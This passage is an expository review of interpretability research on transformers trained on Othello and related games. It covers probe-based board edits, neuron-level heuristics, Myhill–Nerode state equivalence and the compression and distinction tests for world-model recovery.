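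A failed edit doesn't prove that a network ignores its board, however. Brodjian and colleagues also trained networks on a simulated world of two moving discs. Editing the discs' positions along probe directions failed, but a separate map, trained to turn a true state into activations, could still set the network's state.

Chess gives another reason to be careful when interpreting failed edits. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) compares two ways of editing the board encoded in a chess-playing transformer, and judges them by how much probability the network then gives to legal moves. Edits with linear probes succeeded 88% of the time and edits with sparse autoencoders 41%. Both methods edited the same network, so much of the difference must come from the editing tool.

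Successful edits can also mislead about whether a network uses a feature. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* examines a direction in another chess transformer for absolute pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing its king. Changing the activations along that direction changed the network's evaluation of positions, but two controls, one of them a placebo direction for a broader concept, cast doubt on whether the network was acting on the pin. The Othello experiments of Li and colleagues and of Nanda and colleagues compare edits only with no edit, not with a placebo. Their scoring makes up for much of this, because an arbitrary change to the activations might well alter the predictions but would hardly ever produce the exact set of moves that is legal on one particular altered board.

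### One board for two sets of rules

Chawla and colleagues used edits to test whether a network that learns two games represents each game's board separately. They trained networks on an even mixture of ordinary Othello and one variant. In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of an outflanked line, so a line of three keeps its middle disc. In DelFlank, players may move next to any disc of their own colour, and outflanked discs disappear instead of flipping. They trained separate linear probes for each game, then edited the network's board in one game with the probe from the other, adding that probe's directions at all eight layers. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with the matching probe.

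Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network uses one shared board for both games. Their evidence is stronger for the shared representation than for the transfer between games. The probe directions for ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and later layers, so the two probes were nearly identical and transfer was almost guaranteed. For DelFlank the similarity was about 0.67, so a push along the other game's direction still moves the vector two-thirds as far along the correct one. They used a strong push and note that editing all the layers may do more than necessary, which could hide a real difference between the probes.

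A third pairing compares Othello with a variant called Iago, which has the same rules but uses a fixed scrambling to change which token stands for which square. The probe directions for the two games had a similarity of only about 0.03. After the best rotation of one set onto the other, the similarity reached 0.98, against 0.68 for random directions rotated in the same way. One rotation, applied to the activations at any of the first seven layers, also made the network continue an ordinary Othello game correctly in Iago's vocabulary. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is blind guessing, the network scored close to 1 with the rotation and −2.9 without it. The later layers therefore seem to work on the structure of the board, regardless of which tokens represent the moves.

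Although the network represents the board in a shared way for ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, it still has to weigh the two games by their probability, because many move histories are legal in both but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues found that it computes a separate signal for which game it is in, mostly in the feed-forward part of the fourth layer, and that one attention head in the fifth layer passes the signal on. They measured how much of the probability on moves legal in only one of the games went to ordinary Othello moves. Pushing the signal towards Othello raised this share from 0.48 to 0.68, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip cut it to 0.01. Doing the same with another head in the fifth layer had no effect.

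In a related test, adding the game signal to the vector at the fifth layer shifted the network towards NoMidFlip moves. The accuracy with which probes could read the NoMidFlip board hardly changed, even on the squares where the two games' boards differ. So in this network the output depends on something besides the encoded board. A network trained only on Othello would not need a game signal, but the example shows that board edits can succeed even when something else also influences the output.

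### How the network works out the board

The easiest part of the board for the network to work out is which squares hold discs. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy this information from earlier positions in the move sequence. For each move, the heads' output points almost directly away from the probe's "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. After this step, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the moves of the player about to move and others only to the opponent's, which gives the network a record of who played where.

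Flips are harder to work out. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, looked for feed-forward neurons that help with this. They describe neuron 421 in the second layer by a rule: if the latest move is A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". ("Theirs" is the same label as "yours". It means the disc belongs to the opponent of the player about to move, and here that opponent has just played A4.) A neuron in the first layer suppresses neuron 421 unless B4 appears earlier in the history. Attention heads carry the information about B4 to this first-layer neuron.

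The rule is a reasonable guess because D4 is always occupied, and a player who moves to A4 with B4 and C4 occupied has often outflanked discs along that row. But the rule ignores the discs' colours, so it is sometimes wrong. The table shows the true result for four possible arrangements of the row before the move to A4, alongside the rule's answer, which is always "theirs" on all three squares.

| B4, C4, D4 before A4 | B4, C4, D4 after A4 | Squares the rule gets right |
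|---|---|---|
| mine, mine, theirs | theirs, theirs, theirs | 3 |
| mine, theirs, mine | theirs, theirs, mine | 2 |
| theirs, mine, mine | theirs, mine, mine | 1 |
| mine, mine, mine, with E4 also mine and F4 empty | mine, mine, mine | 0 |

In the last two rows the move flips nothing along the row, so it must have been legal along another line. Lin and colleagues report that when the neuron fires wrongly in this way, the network settles on the correct state of the squares only in later layers.

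A readable board can come from rules like this because the network adds their results together. Each layer adds to the running vector, so a linear probe's score for "theirs" on a given square is also a sum,

score = Σ aᵢ (uᵢ · w),

where aᵢ is how strongly component i fires, uᵢ is the vector it adds when it does, and w is the probe's direction for that label. Suppose that on some board D4 is "mine" and the A4 rule pushes it one unit towards "theirs". If two other rules, about a column and a diagonal through D4, each push it one unit towards "mine", the total comes out right. On a rare board where neither of those rules applies, the total comes out wrong. With many overlapping rules the errors become infrequent but don't disappear, and they should cluster on boards with unusual combinations of discs. Lin and colleagues saw signs of this adding and cancelling. Across the first five layers,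 the probe's confidence in individual squares repeatedly rose and fell, as if later rules were correcting earlier ones.

### From the board to the legal moves

Once the board is available, the network can find legal moves by looking for runs of opposing discs that a move would outflank. Each combination of direction and run length is a separate *pattern*. The corner A1, for example, has three directions with runs of one to six discs, which makes 18 patterns. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns over the whole board and looked for neurons that fire when any of a group of patterns for the same move is present. They found 610 that did so with an F1 score above 0.99 on 60,000 boards. In the fifth to seventh layers, these neurons covered 75% of all patterns. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 and including neurons that serve several moves raised the coverage to 91%.

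Switching off one of these neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, and changed the probabilities of other moves by 0.03%. Switching off similar neurons in the last layer raised the probability of the move by 15% on average. Lin and colleagues think that the last layer lowers the probability of moves that are already too probable, because the best prediction in random games is an even split among the legal moves.

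*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, by Singh, Wen and colleagues, automates the search for rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict how strongly the neuron fires, using a series of at most four yes-or-no questions about the true board, the latest move and the discs it had flipped. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in firing for 913 of 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Simpler methods, including a weighted sum of the same features, did worse. Singh and colleagues point out that the 45% partly reflects a limit of the method, since four questions cannot describe a rule about a long line of discs.

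They then replaced the neurons that the trees described well with the trees' outputs, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed those neurons, or fixed each one at its average value, performance dropped sharply, most of all in the sixth and seventh layers. The replacement test is a little weaker than it looks, because the trees take the true board as input and so give the network correct information that its own neurons would have had to work out.

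Singh and colleagues ran a more targeted test on single moves. For each square, they picked one pattern that makes the move legal and switched off the neurons whose trees responded to it. They then compared boards where only that pattern made the move legal with control boards where only a different one did. Averaged over all 60 squares, the probability of the move dropped by 0.057 on the targeted boards and 0.031 on the control boards, a ratio of about two. Outside the central sixteen squares, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of targeted cases and 0.76% of control cases. Their abstract's claim that the effect is five to ten times stronger than in the controls holds only for the most drastic drops on these outer squares.

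Most moves kept more than a tenth of their original probability after the removal. Even on the outer squares, about two-thirds of the targeted cases did. Singh and colleagues conclude that mechanisms their trees miss also contribute to the predictions. They also cite work by Maar (2025) on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next. Single-neuron rules do not describe these circuits.

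### A bag of heuristics or an algorithm in parallel

Lin and colleagues' best guess is that Othello-GPT updates the board using many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, and has no compact algorithm for doing so. They cannot rule out that it has such an algorithm alongside the rules.

A commenter on their post objects that any fast parallel computation looks like this up close. In a circuit that adds two numbers in a fixed number of steps, each gate performs a trivial operation on a few bits, and none of them looks like addition. A program that checks Othello moves with a few nested loops also runs as a long list of local checks, and the loops would disappear if all the checks ran at once. The commenter proposes a better criterion from circuit theory, under which a collection of local rules implements an algorithm if a short description can generate the whole collection.

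Another commenter notes that the network has few ways to compute the board. Updating it after every move, the natural procedure, would require finished boards from earlier positions, but a transformer computes those at the same depth as the current board, so they aren't ready in time. In reply, one of the post's contributors agrees that a large set of rules may be close to the best this architecture can do.

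The argument applies differently to the two halves of the task, finding legal moves and tracking flips. The 1,036 patterns are the rule for legal moves written out in full, with one pattern for each possible combination of empty square, direction and length of run. A network with an accurate detector for each pattern would apply that rule exactly, in parallel, so "heuristic" is a poor word for this part, although the coverage that Lin and colleagues measured is incomplete. The A4 rule, by contrast, gives wrong answers on some boards that legal play can reach, so it is not a correct account of flipping, however it is rearranged. Lin and colleagues add that the rule does not carry over to other lines of squares, but this is weak evidence against an algorithm, because a parallel circuit would need a separate neuron for each line anyway. It matters more whether similar neurons exist for most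 other lines, and whether their errors cancel on every board or only on common ones. The network's remaining mistakes, which are most frequent late in the game, suggest that the errors cancel only on common boards.

### What the edits leave open

The edits show that the encoded board affects the synthetic network's output, but they don't rule out other influences. Each edit changes one square's label and leaves everything else in the activations unchanged, including anything else that affects the prediction.

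Singh and colleagues looked for a second copy of the board. They trained a probe for each square after the sixth layer, removed the probes' directions from the activations, and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes scored 33%, which they describe as chance, and they conclude that the representation is unique. That score is odd because always answering "empty" would be right nearly half the time. Either the scoring weighted the labels equally or the new probes trained badly. Even if the score is sound, the result covers only linear probes at one layer. They do not report how removing the directions affected the predicted moves, which would have tested whether the network needs this copy of the board.

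There is direct evidence that the network can also find legal moves without first computing the whole board. Nanda and colleagues read provisional predictions from every layer and compared the first layer that ranked all the legal moves above the illegal ones with the first layer from which their probes decoded the whole board. From about move 30 onwards, the predictions were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. It still happened when they required the probes to decode only 90% of the board, or only the squares that made the legal moves playable. The network may be using simple cues, such as whether discs surround an empty square. Yet edits to the encoded board in the second half of the game still worked, with average errors of 0.11, so the network seems to use both methods.

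All these experiments compare a history with an edited version of itself, not with a different history that leads to the same board. A network could therefore pass every editing test above and still predict different moves after two such histories.

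## Behavioural equivalence: when two histories count as the same state

To compare a network's behaviour after two different histories, researchers need a rule for when the behaviour should be the same. Formal language theory, the study of sets of sequences and the machines that recognise them, has had such a rule since the 1950s. The rule depends only on which sequences are legal, so researchers can apply it without looking at the network's activations.

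### Othello as a finite automaton

A *deterministic finite automaton* is a machine that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and is always in one of finitely many states. It has five parts, (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F): a finite set of states Q, a finite set of symbols Σ, a function δ that gives the next state from the current state and the symbol just read, a start state q₀, and a set F of accepting states. The machine accepts a sequence if reading it from q₀ ends in a state in F.

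For Othello, the symbols are the 60 playable squares, and a state can be a board together with the player to move. The function δ applies the rules for flipping discs and forfeiting turns, and any illegal move leads to a reject state that the machine can never leave. Every other state is accepting, so the machine accepts exactly the legal histories.

Many different automata accept the same sequences. A wasteful one could use the whole list of moves so far as its state, and it would still accept exactly the legal games. To find out which differences between histories matter for the game itself, call two histories s₁ and s₂ *Myhill–Nerode equivalent* if, for every continuation x,

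s₁x is legal if and only if s₂x is legal.

The histories C4, C3, D3 and D3, C3, C4 are equivalent because they reach the same board with White to move. The histories C4, C3 and C4, E3 are not equivalent, because Black can legally play E6 only after the first, where it outflanks the white disc on E5. After the second, the discs on E3, E4 and E5 are all white and the square beyond them is empty, so E6 would not outflank any discs.

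Two histories are equivalent if they have the same accepted continuations. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s that a finite automaton can recognise a set of sequences exactly when this relation sorts all sequences into finitely many classes, and that the smallest such automaton has one state per class. Equivalent histories stay equivalent after the same further move, so the classes themselves can serve as states. No automaton can have fewer states, because two histories that lead it to the same state have the same accepted continuations and so belong to the same class.

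The finiteness part of the theorem is trivial for Othello, which has finitely many games. The useful part is that the smallest automaton is unique up to the names of its states, which defines "the state of the game" without referring to a board. A researcher can find out which histories a network treats as equivalent by checking which continuations it accepts after each one, even if the network is a closed system that returns only probabilities.

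### Is the Othello board the state?

The board and the player to move determine every legal continuation, so two histories that share both are equivalent. The converse is false, most clearly for finished games. Keller's *Reversi* gives two very short examples. In the first, the moves E6, F4, E3, F6, G5, D6, E7, F5, C5 leave thirteen black discs and no white ones. In the second, the moves D3, C5, E6, D2, C4, F5, C6, B5, D6, D7 leave fourteen white discs and no black ones. Neither player can move on either board, so neither history has a legal continuation, and the two are equivalent despite their different boards.

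Equivalent boards also occur before a game is over. Suppose only A1 is empty. A move there can outflank discs only along row 1, column A and the diagonal from A1 to H8, none of which contains B3. Two boards that differ only in the colour of the disc on B3 therefore allow the same continuations. The same holds earlier in the game for any disc whose row, column and diagonals are all full, because no later move can fall on a line through it.

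With one square left, the only possible continuation is a move on that square by whichever player can make it, and the tokens don't record who moved. The empty square can be any of 60, so these histories fall into at most 61 classes, one for each square that a player can still fill and one for finished games, although legal play reaches far more boards than that. A vocabulary with a token for passes raises the maximum to 121, because a pass followed by the last move then differs from the last move alone. The makers of the Othello program Egaroucid also count sequences of moves both ways, with a pass as one move and as none.

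The Myhill–Nerode state is therefore coarser than the board, most clearly near the end of the game. A network could predict legal moves perfectly without representing the colours of discs that can no longer affect which moves are legal. This may partly explain why Nanda and colleagues' probes fail more often on late boards, but errors on discs that still matter would need another explanation.

In another respect the board carries too little information. A complete state also includes the player to move, and the number of discs no longer determines this once someone has passed. Keller describes a game in which Black has to pass after the eighth move. White then makes the ninth move as well, so Black is to move with thirteen discs on the board. Without the pass, it would be White's turn.

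It is harder to say whether the same board can arise with Black to move after one history and White to move after another. One history would need an odd number of passes and the other an even number. Both players would also need a legal move on that board, since otherwise the turn goes to the only player who can move. The rules don't forbid this, and it probably happens in the middle of the game, where a typical board has many histories, but Keller gives no example. A network that treated two such histories as the same state would be wrong.

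### Recovering the automaton

Vafa and colleagues use these ideas to define success. A network *recovers* an automaton if, after every legal history, it accepts exactly the legal continuations. In practice, it accepts a continuation if it gives each move a probability above a threshold ε. The threshold must be greater than zero because a transformer's final step gives every token some positive probability, so with a threshold of zero the network would accept every continuation.

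They then prove that a network recovers the automaton if and only if, after every legal history, the single moves it accepts are exactly the legal next moves. One direction is immediate, because a single move is a continuation of length one. For the other, a continuation a₁a₂…aₖ of a legal history s is legal exactly when each move is legal after the ones before it, because the automaton can't leave the reject state. The network accepts the continuation exactly when it accepts each of those moves in turn. As long as the moves so far are legal, the network and the automaton accept the same next moves, so both reject at the first illegal move.

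The proposition justifies the ordinary practice of checking next moves only if the network is perfect, meaning right after every legal history. Researchers can't check every history, because there are about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ of them at twenty plies (a ply is one player's move), according to *Number of possible Reversi games at the end of the n-th ply* (Brobecker, 2006). Researchers can only estimate an error rate from a sample, and the proposition does not cover a network that is nearly always right.

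### Why nearly exact is not nearly recovered

Vafa and colleagues show the gap with a simplified game of Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and n rows until it is full, even if somebody gets four in a row. A move is legal if its column has room, so the state is just the number of discs in each column.

A model that gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7, whatever the history, keeps no information about the grid. Its predictions are still wrong only when a column is full. If every combination of column heights counts equally, a given column is full in one out of n + 1 states on a grid with n rows. A random guess is therefore legal in 86% of cases with six rows and 99.9% with 1,000, so this model would score almost perfectly on the next-move test on the taller grid.

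The model's mistakes show up only in longer continuations. Suppose a grid has six rows and seven columns. In one state, column 1 holds three discs and column 2 is empty. In another, column 1 is empty and column 2 holds three discs. The other columns are equally full in both states and still have room, so all seven moves are legal in both. But four consecutive moves in column 1 are legal only in the second state, because in the first the column has room for only three more discs.

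Vafa and colleagues call the continuations that are legal from both states the *interior* of the pair, and the ones that separate the two states, at their last move and no earlier, the *boundary*:

interior(q₁, q₂) = L(q₁) ∩ L(q₂),

boundary(q₁, q₂) = {a₁…aₖ in L(q₁) but not in L(q₂), with a₁…aⱼ in the interior for every j < k},

where L(q) is the set of continuations that are legal from state q. In the example above, column 1 three times running is in the interior, and column 1 four times is on the boundary from the second state to the first. The order matters, since the boundary in the other direction contains four moves in column 2. For one pair of Connect-4 states, Vafa and colleagues count about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves in the interior. A test that samples continuations without aiming at the boundary could run for a very long time without telling those two states apart.

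This kind of failure is much less likely in Othello. Most squares are illegal at any moment, and which ones are legal depends on the colours of the discs, so a model can't predict legal moves well while ignoring the board. The Connect-4 model shows that good next-move prediction doesn't guarantee recovery of the board state, but it doesn't show how large the gap between prediction and recovery is in Othello. Some gap is still possible, because boards with the same legal next moves can differ in which moves are legal later.

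### Two scores built on the boundary

Vafa and colleagues compare the true boundary between two states with the boundary that the network's own behaviour implies. Take a history s₁ that leads to state q₁ and a history s₂ that leads to q₂. The network's boundary consists of the continuations that it accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂, again at the last move and no earlier. *Boundary recall* is the share of the true boundary that the network gets right,

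recall = |true boundary ∩ (accepted after s₁, rejected after s₂)| / |true boundary|,

and *boundary precision* is the share of the network's boundary that is genuine,

precision = |network's boundary ∩ (legal from q₁, illegal from q₂)| / |network's boundary|.

For the *distinction* scores, Vafa and colleagues choose two different states and report both precision and recall. For the *compression* score, they choose one state and two histories that lead to it. The true boundary is then empty, so recall is undefined and every separating continuation that the network produces is an error. Precision for such a pair is 0 if the network produces any separating continuations, and they set it to 1 if it produces none. The compression score is the average of these zeros and ones, so a score of 0.5 means that the network produced no separating continuations for half the pairs, not that it was half consistent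 on a typical pair.

A high compression score is informative only when distinction recall is also high. The Connect-4 model that ignores the grid accepts everything after every history, so it passes every compression test but has a distinction recall of zero. In Othello, a network that gave each of the 60 squares a probability of 1/60, about 1.7%, would also score a perfect 1 on compression at a threshold of 1%.

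### The Othello procedure

A full comparison would require running the network on exponentially many continuations, so Vafa and colleagues test only a sample. They describe the compression test on Othello as follows.

1. Simulate 1,000 random games and list the boards that at least two different games visit.
2. Pick one of those boards at random, with two different histories s₁ and s₂ that lead to it.
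3. Let the network play on from s₁ to the end of the game 30 times, allowing only moves to which it gives a probability above 0.01.
4. Feed the same 30 continuations to the network after s₂, and check that every move still gets more than 0.01.
5. Score the pair 0 if any move fails and 1 if none does.

Each score is the average of 1,000 repetitions of the test. It is an upper bound on the true score, because 30 samples can miss a disagreement but can't create one. Step 4 also checks in only one direction, so it misses any move that the network accepts after s₂ and rejects after s₁.

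In the distinction test, they pick two different boards from the simulated games after the same number of moves. They estimate the two boundaries from 30 complete continuations of each kind, the network's own and randomly chosen legal ones. This test is probably easier than its name suggests. Two random games have usually filled different squares after the same number of moves, so many of the sampled continuations separate the boards within a move or two because a square is free on one board and occupied on the other. A network can get many of those cases right without tracking any flips. Pairs of boards that differ only in the colour of a disc or two would be a harder test, but random sampling rarely produces them.

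The description of distinction also relies on every pair of different boards having a boundary. This is true of the states of the smallest automaton but not of Othello boards, as Keller's two finished games show. The effect on the averages should be small unless many of the sampled boards come from the last few moves.

### Where the test boards come from

From a set of 1,000 random games, the compression test uses only boards that two games happen to reach by different routes. Vafa and colleagues don't report how far into the game these boards occur. We can estimate this from counts of Othello openings, though the estimate is not a published result.

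Besides the legal histories, Brobecker counted the boards they lead to, in *Number of different Othello positions at the end of the n-th ply*, and the boards with only one history, in *Number of Othello positions with unique realization*. Other contributors supplied some of the later figures. Subtracting the second count from the first gives the number of boards with more than one history, the only ones the test can use. The last column of the table estimates how many of these boards 1,000 random games would reach by two different histories, if all histories of the same length were equally likely.

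| Moves played | Legal histories | Boards | Boards with several histories | Expected in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56 | 54 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 244 | 236 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 1,396 | 1,288 | 96 | 28 |
| 6 | 8,200 | 7,092 | 932 | 17 |
| 7 | 55,092 | 42,614 | 9,270 | 5 |
| 8 | 390,216 | 269,352 | 77,972 | 1 |
| 9 | 3,005,288 | 1,743,560 | 671,328 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 24,571,056 | 11,922,442 | 5,505,842 | 0.04 |

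No board has two histories before the third move. After three moves, two boards do. One is reached by both C4, C3, D3 and D3, C3, C4, and the other is the same board rotated 180 degrees. Some histories are more likely than others under random play, which raises the expected numbers somewhat but can't change the pattern. Almost every pair in the compression test consists of two histories of three to eight moves, and a set of 1,000 games supplies only about sixty usable boards.

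Most of the shared boards in the compression test come early in the game, so the test gives little evidence about histories that reach the same board through different sequences of thirty or forty moves, where the network has many more flips to work out in different orders. The test does follow each pair to the end of the game, so a network succeeds only if the difference between the two openings has no lasting effect on which moves it accepts. Skipped turns can have little effect on the test, because few of the shared boards come late enough for a player to have had to pass.

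The small number of boards also affects how precise the score is. Vafa and colleagues' description doesn't make clear whether they drew all 1,000 repetitions from one batch of games or simulated a new batch each time. If they used one batch, they tested the same sixty or so boards repeatedly, and the standard errors they report are too small. If they simulated new batches, this problem doesn't arise.

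The simulated games are random, like those the synthetic network was trained on. Expert openings follow a much narrower set of lines, so many of these histories would be unlike the championship network's training games from the first few moves.

### How strict the compression score is

After a history of three to eight moves, a game has a little over fifty moves left. Thirty continuations of that length amount to about 1,500 checks per pair, and a pair passes only if every check succeeds. If the checks were independent and the network disagreed with itself on a share r of them, the chance of passing would be

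(1 − r)¹⁵⁰⁰.

| Disagreement rate r | Chance that a pair passes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | under 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98.5% |

A network that is consistent on 99.9% of checks would thus score about 0.22, which looks like a failure. On the same assumption, the synthetic network's score of 0.98 corresponds to one disagreement in about 74,000 checks. One disagreement in about 280 is enough to bring the score below 0.005, which rounds to the zero that the championship network received. So the score can separate good networks from nearly perfect ones, but it can't separate a network that fails one check in 280 from one that fails every other check.

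In practice, the checks are not independent. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on turn-by-turn directions for the shortest routes through Manhattan and varied the number of sampled continuations in the test. Its compression score was 0.14 with ten samples, 0.12 with twenty and 0.10 with thirty. If every pair had the same chance of failing on each sample, the score with thirty samples would have been 0.14³, or about 0.003. The much smaller drop suggests that some pairs of histories fail within a few samples, while others pass almost regardless of how many are drawn. This clustering lets more pairs pass at the same average rate of disagreement, so the rates calculated above from the scores are minimums. The championship network therefore gives inconsistent predictions on at least one check in 280.

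The all-or-nothing rule follows from the definition of equivalence, because a single continuation can show that two histories are different states. The rule is a reasonable way to decide whether a network has exactly the right states. A report that also gave the share of failed checks and the move at which the first failure occurs would better show how close the network comes.

### The threshold

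The threshold of 0.01 decides which moves a network accepts, so the scores depend on it. Vafa and colleagues tested other values on the Manhattan networks. The table shows the results for the network trained on shortest routes and for another trained on random walks through the streets.

| Threshold | Compression, shortest routes | Compression, random walks | Distinction recall, random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
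| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

As the threshold falls, the networks accept more moves, so they more often accept the same moves after equivalent histories. At the lowest value the random-walk network can hardly tell different states apart, and its recall collapses. Vafa and colleagues rightly conclude that the verdict is stable, because no threshold gives any of the networks full marks on all the scores, but the size of the failure varies greatly with the threshold. At 0.0001 the random-walk network scores 0.79 on compression with almost perfect distinction, a much milder result than its 0.16 at a threshold of 0.1.

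Vafa and colleagues also tried two other rules for accepting a move. One takes the k most probable moves, and the other takes the most probable moves until their probabilities add up to a set share p. The random-walk network did best under both rules, and none of the networks recovered the map. All of these checks used street maps, and the paper reports none for Othello, where the threshold affects the two networks very differently.

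The exact value of the 1% threshold should hardly matter for the synthetic network, because few moves get a probability near 1%. The network splits probability evenly among the legal moves, so each gets about 10% when there are ten, and illegal moves usually get almost nothing.

The championship network predicts the moves of experts, who avoid most legal moves, so many of its probabilities for legal moves must be around or below 1%. Suppose it gives a legal move a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after another that reaches the same board. The pair scores zero, although the two predictions are almost the same. If there were one such borderline move at every turn, the 1,500 sampled moves would include about sixteen of them, and the pair would fail if any one crossed the 1% threshold. The threshold also lowers the network's distinction recall, because a randomly chosen legal continuation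 nearly always contains some move that experts avoid.

The choice of threshold alone can't cause a compression failure. A network that computed its predictions from only the board and the player to move would give identical probabilities after both histories and pass at any threshold. A failure therefore shows that something in the history other than the board affects the output, but it doesn't show that the network has the rules wrong.

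For expert games, the best predictions may depend on the rest of the history as well as the current board. The order in which two players reach a position can reveal which openings they know, and so what they are likely to play next. An ideal predictor of expert games could therefore give different probabilities after two histories that reach the same board, and fail the compression test. In random games, where each player picks evenly among the legal moves, the order of earlier moves doesn't help predict the next one, so an ideal predictor passes.

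## How decodability and behavioural equivalence can disagree

A probe reads a network's activations after a single history, while a compression test compares which continuations the network accepts after two different histories. Both results can be treated as claims about which histories the network groups together, which helps show when they must agree and when they can differ.

### Sorting histories by board, activations and behaviour

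The legal histories of a game can be grouped in three ways. Grouping by board puts two histories together if they lead to the same board. Grouping by activations puts them together if the network's activations at a chosen layer and the latest move are identical for both. Grouping by behaviour puts them together if the network accepts the same continuations after both.

A probe is a function of the activations, so it gives the same labels after any two histories with the same activations. If its labels are always right, those two histories must lead to the same board. A perfect probe therefore establishes

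same activations ⇒ same board.

Perfect distinction means that different boards get different behaviour, which amounts to

same behaviour ⇒ same board,

and perfect compression is the reverse:

same board ⇒ same behaviour.

("Same board" here has to mean the same Myhill–Nerode state, because some different Othello boards allow exactly the same continuations.)

A perfect probe and perfect distinction both require a network to keep different boards apart, but only compression requires it to merge histories that reach the same board. After ten moves of Othello there are about 24.6 million legal histories and 11.9 million boards. A probe can be perfect whether the network has one activation vector per board or one per history. A perfect linear probe also requires the vectors for all histories with a given label to lie on one side of a boundary, but it still does not require any two histories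 to share a vector.

### A world with one door

The possibilities are easy to check in a very small world with one door, closed at the start. The token T toggles the door, W is a wait that changes nothing, and Q is the question of whether the door is open. After Q, the only legal token is the true answer, O for open or C for closed. After the answer, T, W and Q are legal again. For example, T, W, Q, O, T, Q, C is a legal history.

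Without W, a network could pass any test from the position number alone. Each T adds one token and each question with its answer adds two, so the door would be open exactly when the history had an odd number of tokens.

Legal histories fall into four Myhill–Nerode classes, since the door can be open or closed and a question can be pending or not. The histories T and TTT are equivalent, but T and TT are not, because Q followed by O is legal only after T. After any history that doesn't end in Q, the legal next tokens are T, W and Q, whether the door is open or closed. Checking the next token at those points therefore can't show whether a network has kept track of the door, and the test needs a continuation that contains a question.

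### Network A: the right record and the wrong answer

Suppose that network A's activations at the latest position hold two numbers. The first, d, is +1 if the door is open and −1 if it is closed. The second, e, is 1 if the history began with TTT and 0 if it did not. When a question comes, the network answers O if

d(1 − 2e) > 0

and C otherwise. It answers correctly when e is 0 and gives the opposite of the truth when e is 1.

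A linear probe that reads the sign of d gives the correct door state after every history, so the door state is perfectly decodable. The door is open and d is +1 after both T and TTT, but the network accepts Q, O after T and Q, C after TTT. Compression fails for this pair because the two histories reach the same state but the network behaves differently after them.

If T, W and Q are equally likely whenever they are legal, one history in 27 begins with TTT, and the network gets 3.7% of its answers wrong. A random pair of longer histories that reach the same state is split, with e equal to 1 after one and 0 after the other, with probability

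2 × (1/27) × (26/27) ≈ 7%,

so the compression score would be about 0.93. A tester who always paired a history that began with TTT with one that didn't would get a score of 0. The probe's accuracy would be 100% on either choice of histories.

Network A also fails some distinction tests. The door is open after T and closed after TTTT, but the network answers O after both. Such failures are unavoidable with only two possible answers, because any wrong answer is the right answer for the other state.

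In general, though, distinction can be perfect while compression fails. For example, network A could be changed so that it always answers correctly but, after a history that began with TTT, does not accept a second question straight after an answer. It would then accept Q, O, Q after T but not after TTT. That continuation is legal after both, so compression fails. The network's answer to the first question in a continuation still separates an open door from a closed one, so distinction is perfect for histories that end in T or W. The network's behaviour merely sorts histories more finely than the state does. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on random walks through Manhattan showed a similar pattern, with a distinction precision of 0.99, a distinction recall of 1.00 and a compression score of 0.50.

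### Network B: right answers without a record

Network B stores nothing about the door. At each T, its activations hold only the token and its position number. When Q arrives, the network counts the toggles in the whole history and computes whether the number is odd.

A transformer can do this in one layer. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gives a construction for counters of this kind, and a small change to it produces network B. The change is needed because the same weights run at every position, so the original network computes the count everywhere, while network B should compute it only at Q.

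1. The history starts with a dummy token that carries no information.
2. At every token except Q, the attention head puts all its weight on the dummy token, so it collects nothing.
3. At Q, the head spreads its weight over the history. Attention weights always add up to 1, so an even spread would give the share of tokens that are toggles instead of their number. To get around this, the dummy token takes up whatever weight is left when each real token gets exactly 1/(2N), where N is the longest history the network must handle.
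4. Each T contributes 1 and every other token 0, so the head's result is k/(2N), where k is the number of toggles.
5. The feed-forward network turns k into 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, and the last step converts this into O or C.

One way to carry out the fifth step is the sum

k − 2ReLU(k − 1) + 2ReLU(k − 2) − 2ReLU(k − 3) + …,

which goes 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on as k increases. Each further toggle needs a further term, so a network of fixed size can cover only a fixed number of toggles. If the sum stops at the ReLU(k − 2) term, it is correct up to three toggles. At four it gives 2 where it should give 0, and from then on the network would always answer "open".

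For histories up to length N, the network behaves perfectly. It accepts the same continuations after T and TTT, and different ones after T and TT. But a probe at the last T of a history recovers only the token and the position number, which beyond the first few tokens predict the door's state barely better than chance.

The probe would succeed at Q, after the attention layer, but that shows little because the network is about to output the answer. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* calls a world model "emergent" only if no simple function of the output already reveals it. A probe could also work out the door's state from the activations at all positions together, since they include every token, but it would have to count the toggles itself, which is the computation the network does at Q.

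Training would put little pressure on a network to track the door at each T, because the right prediction there never depends on the door. In Othello, by contrast, the legal moves change with the board at every step, so a network needs much of the board all the time. If a disc affects no current move, the network could compute its state later, when it matters. But the accurate probes on the synthetic network show that this network generally encodes nearly every square.

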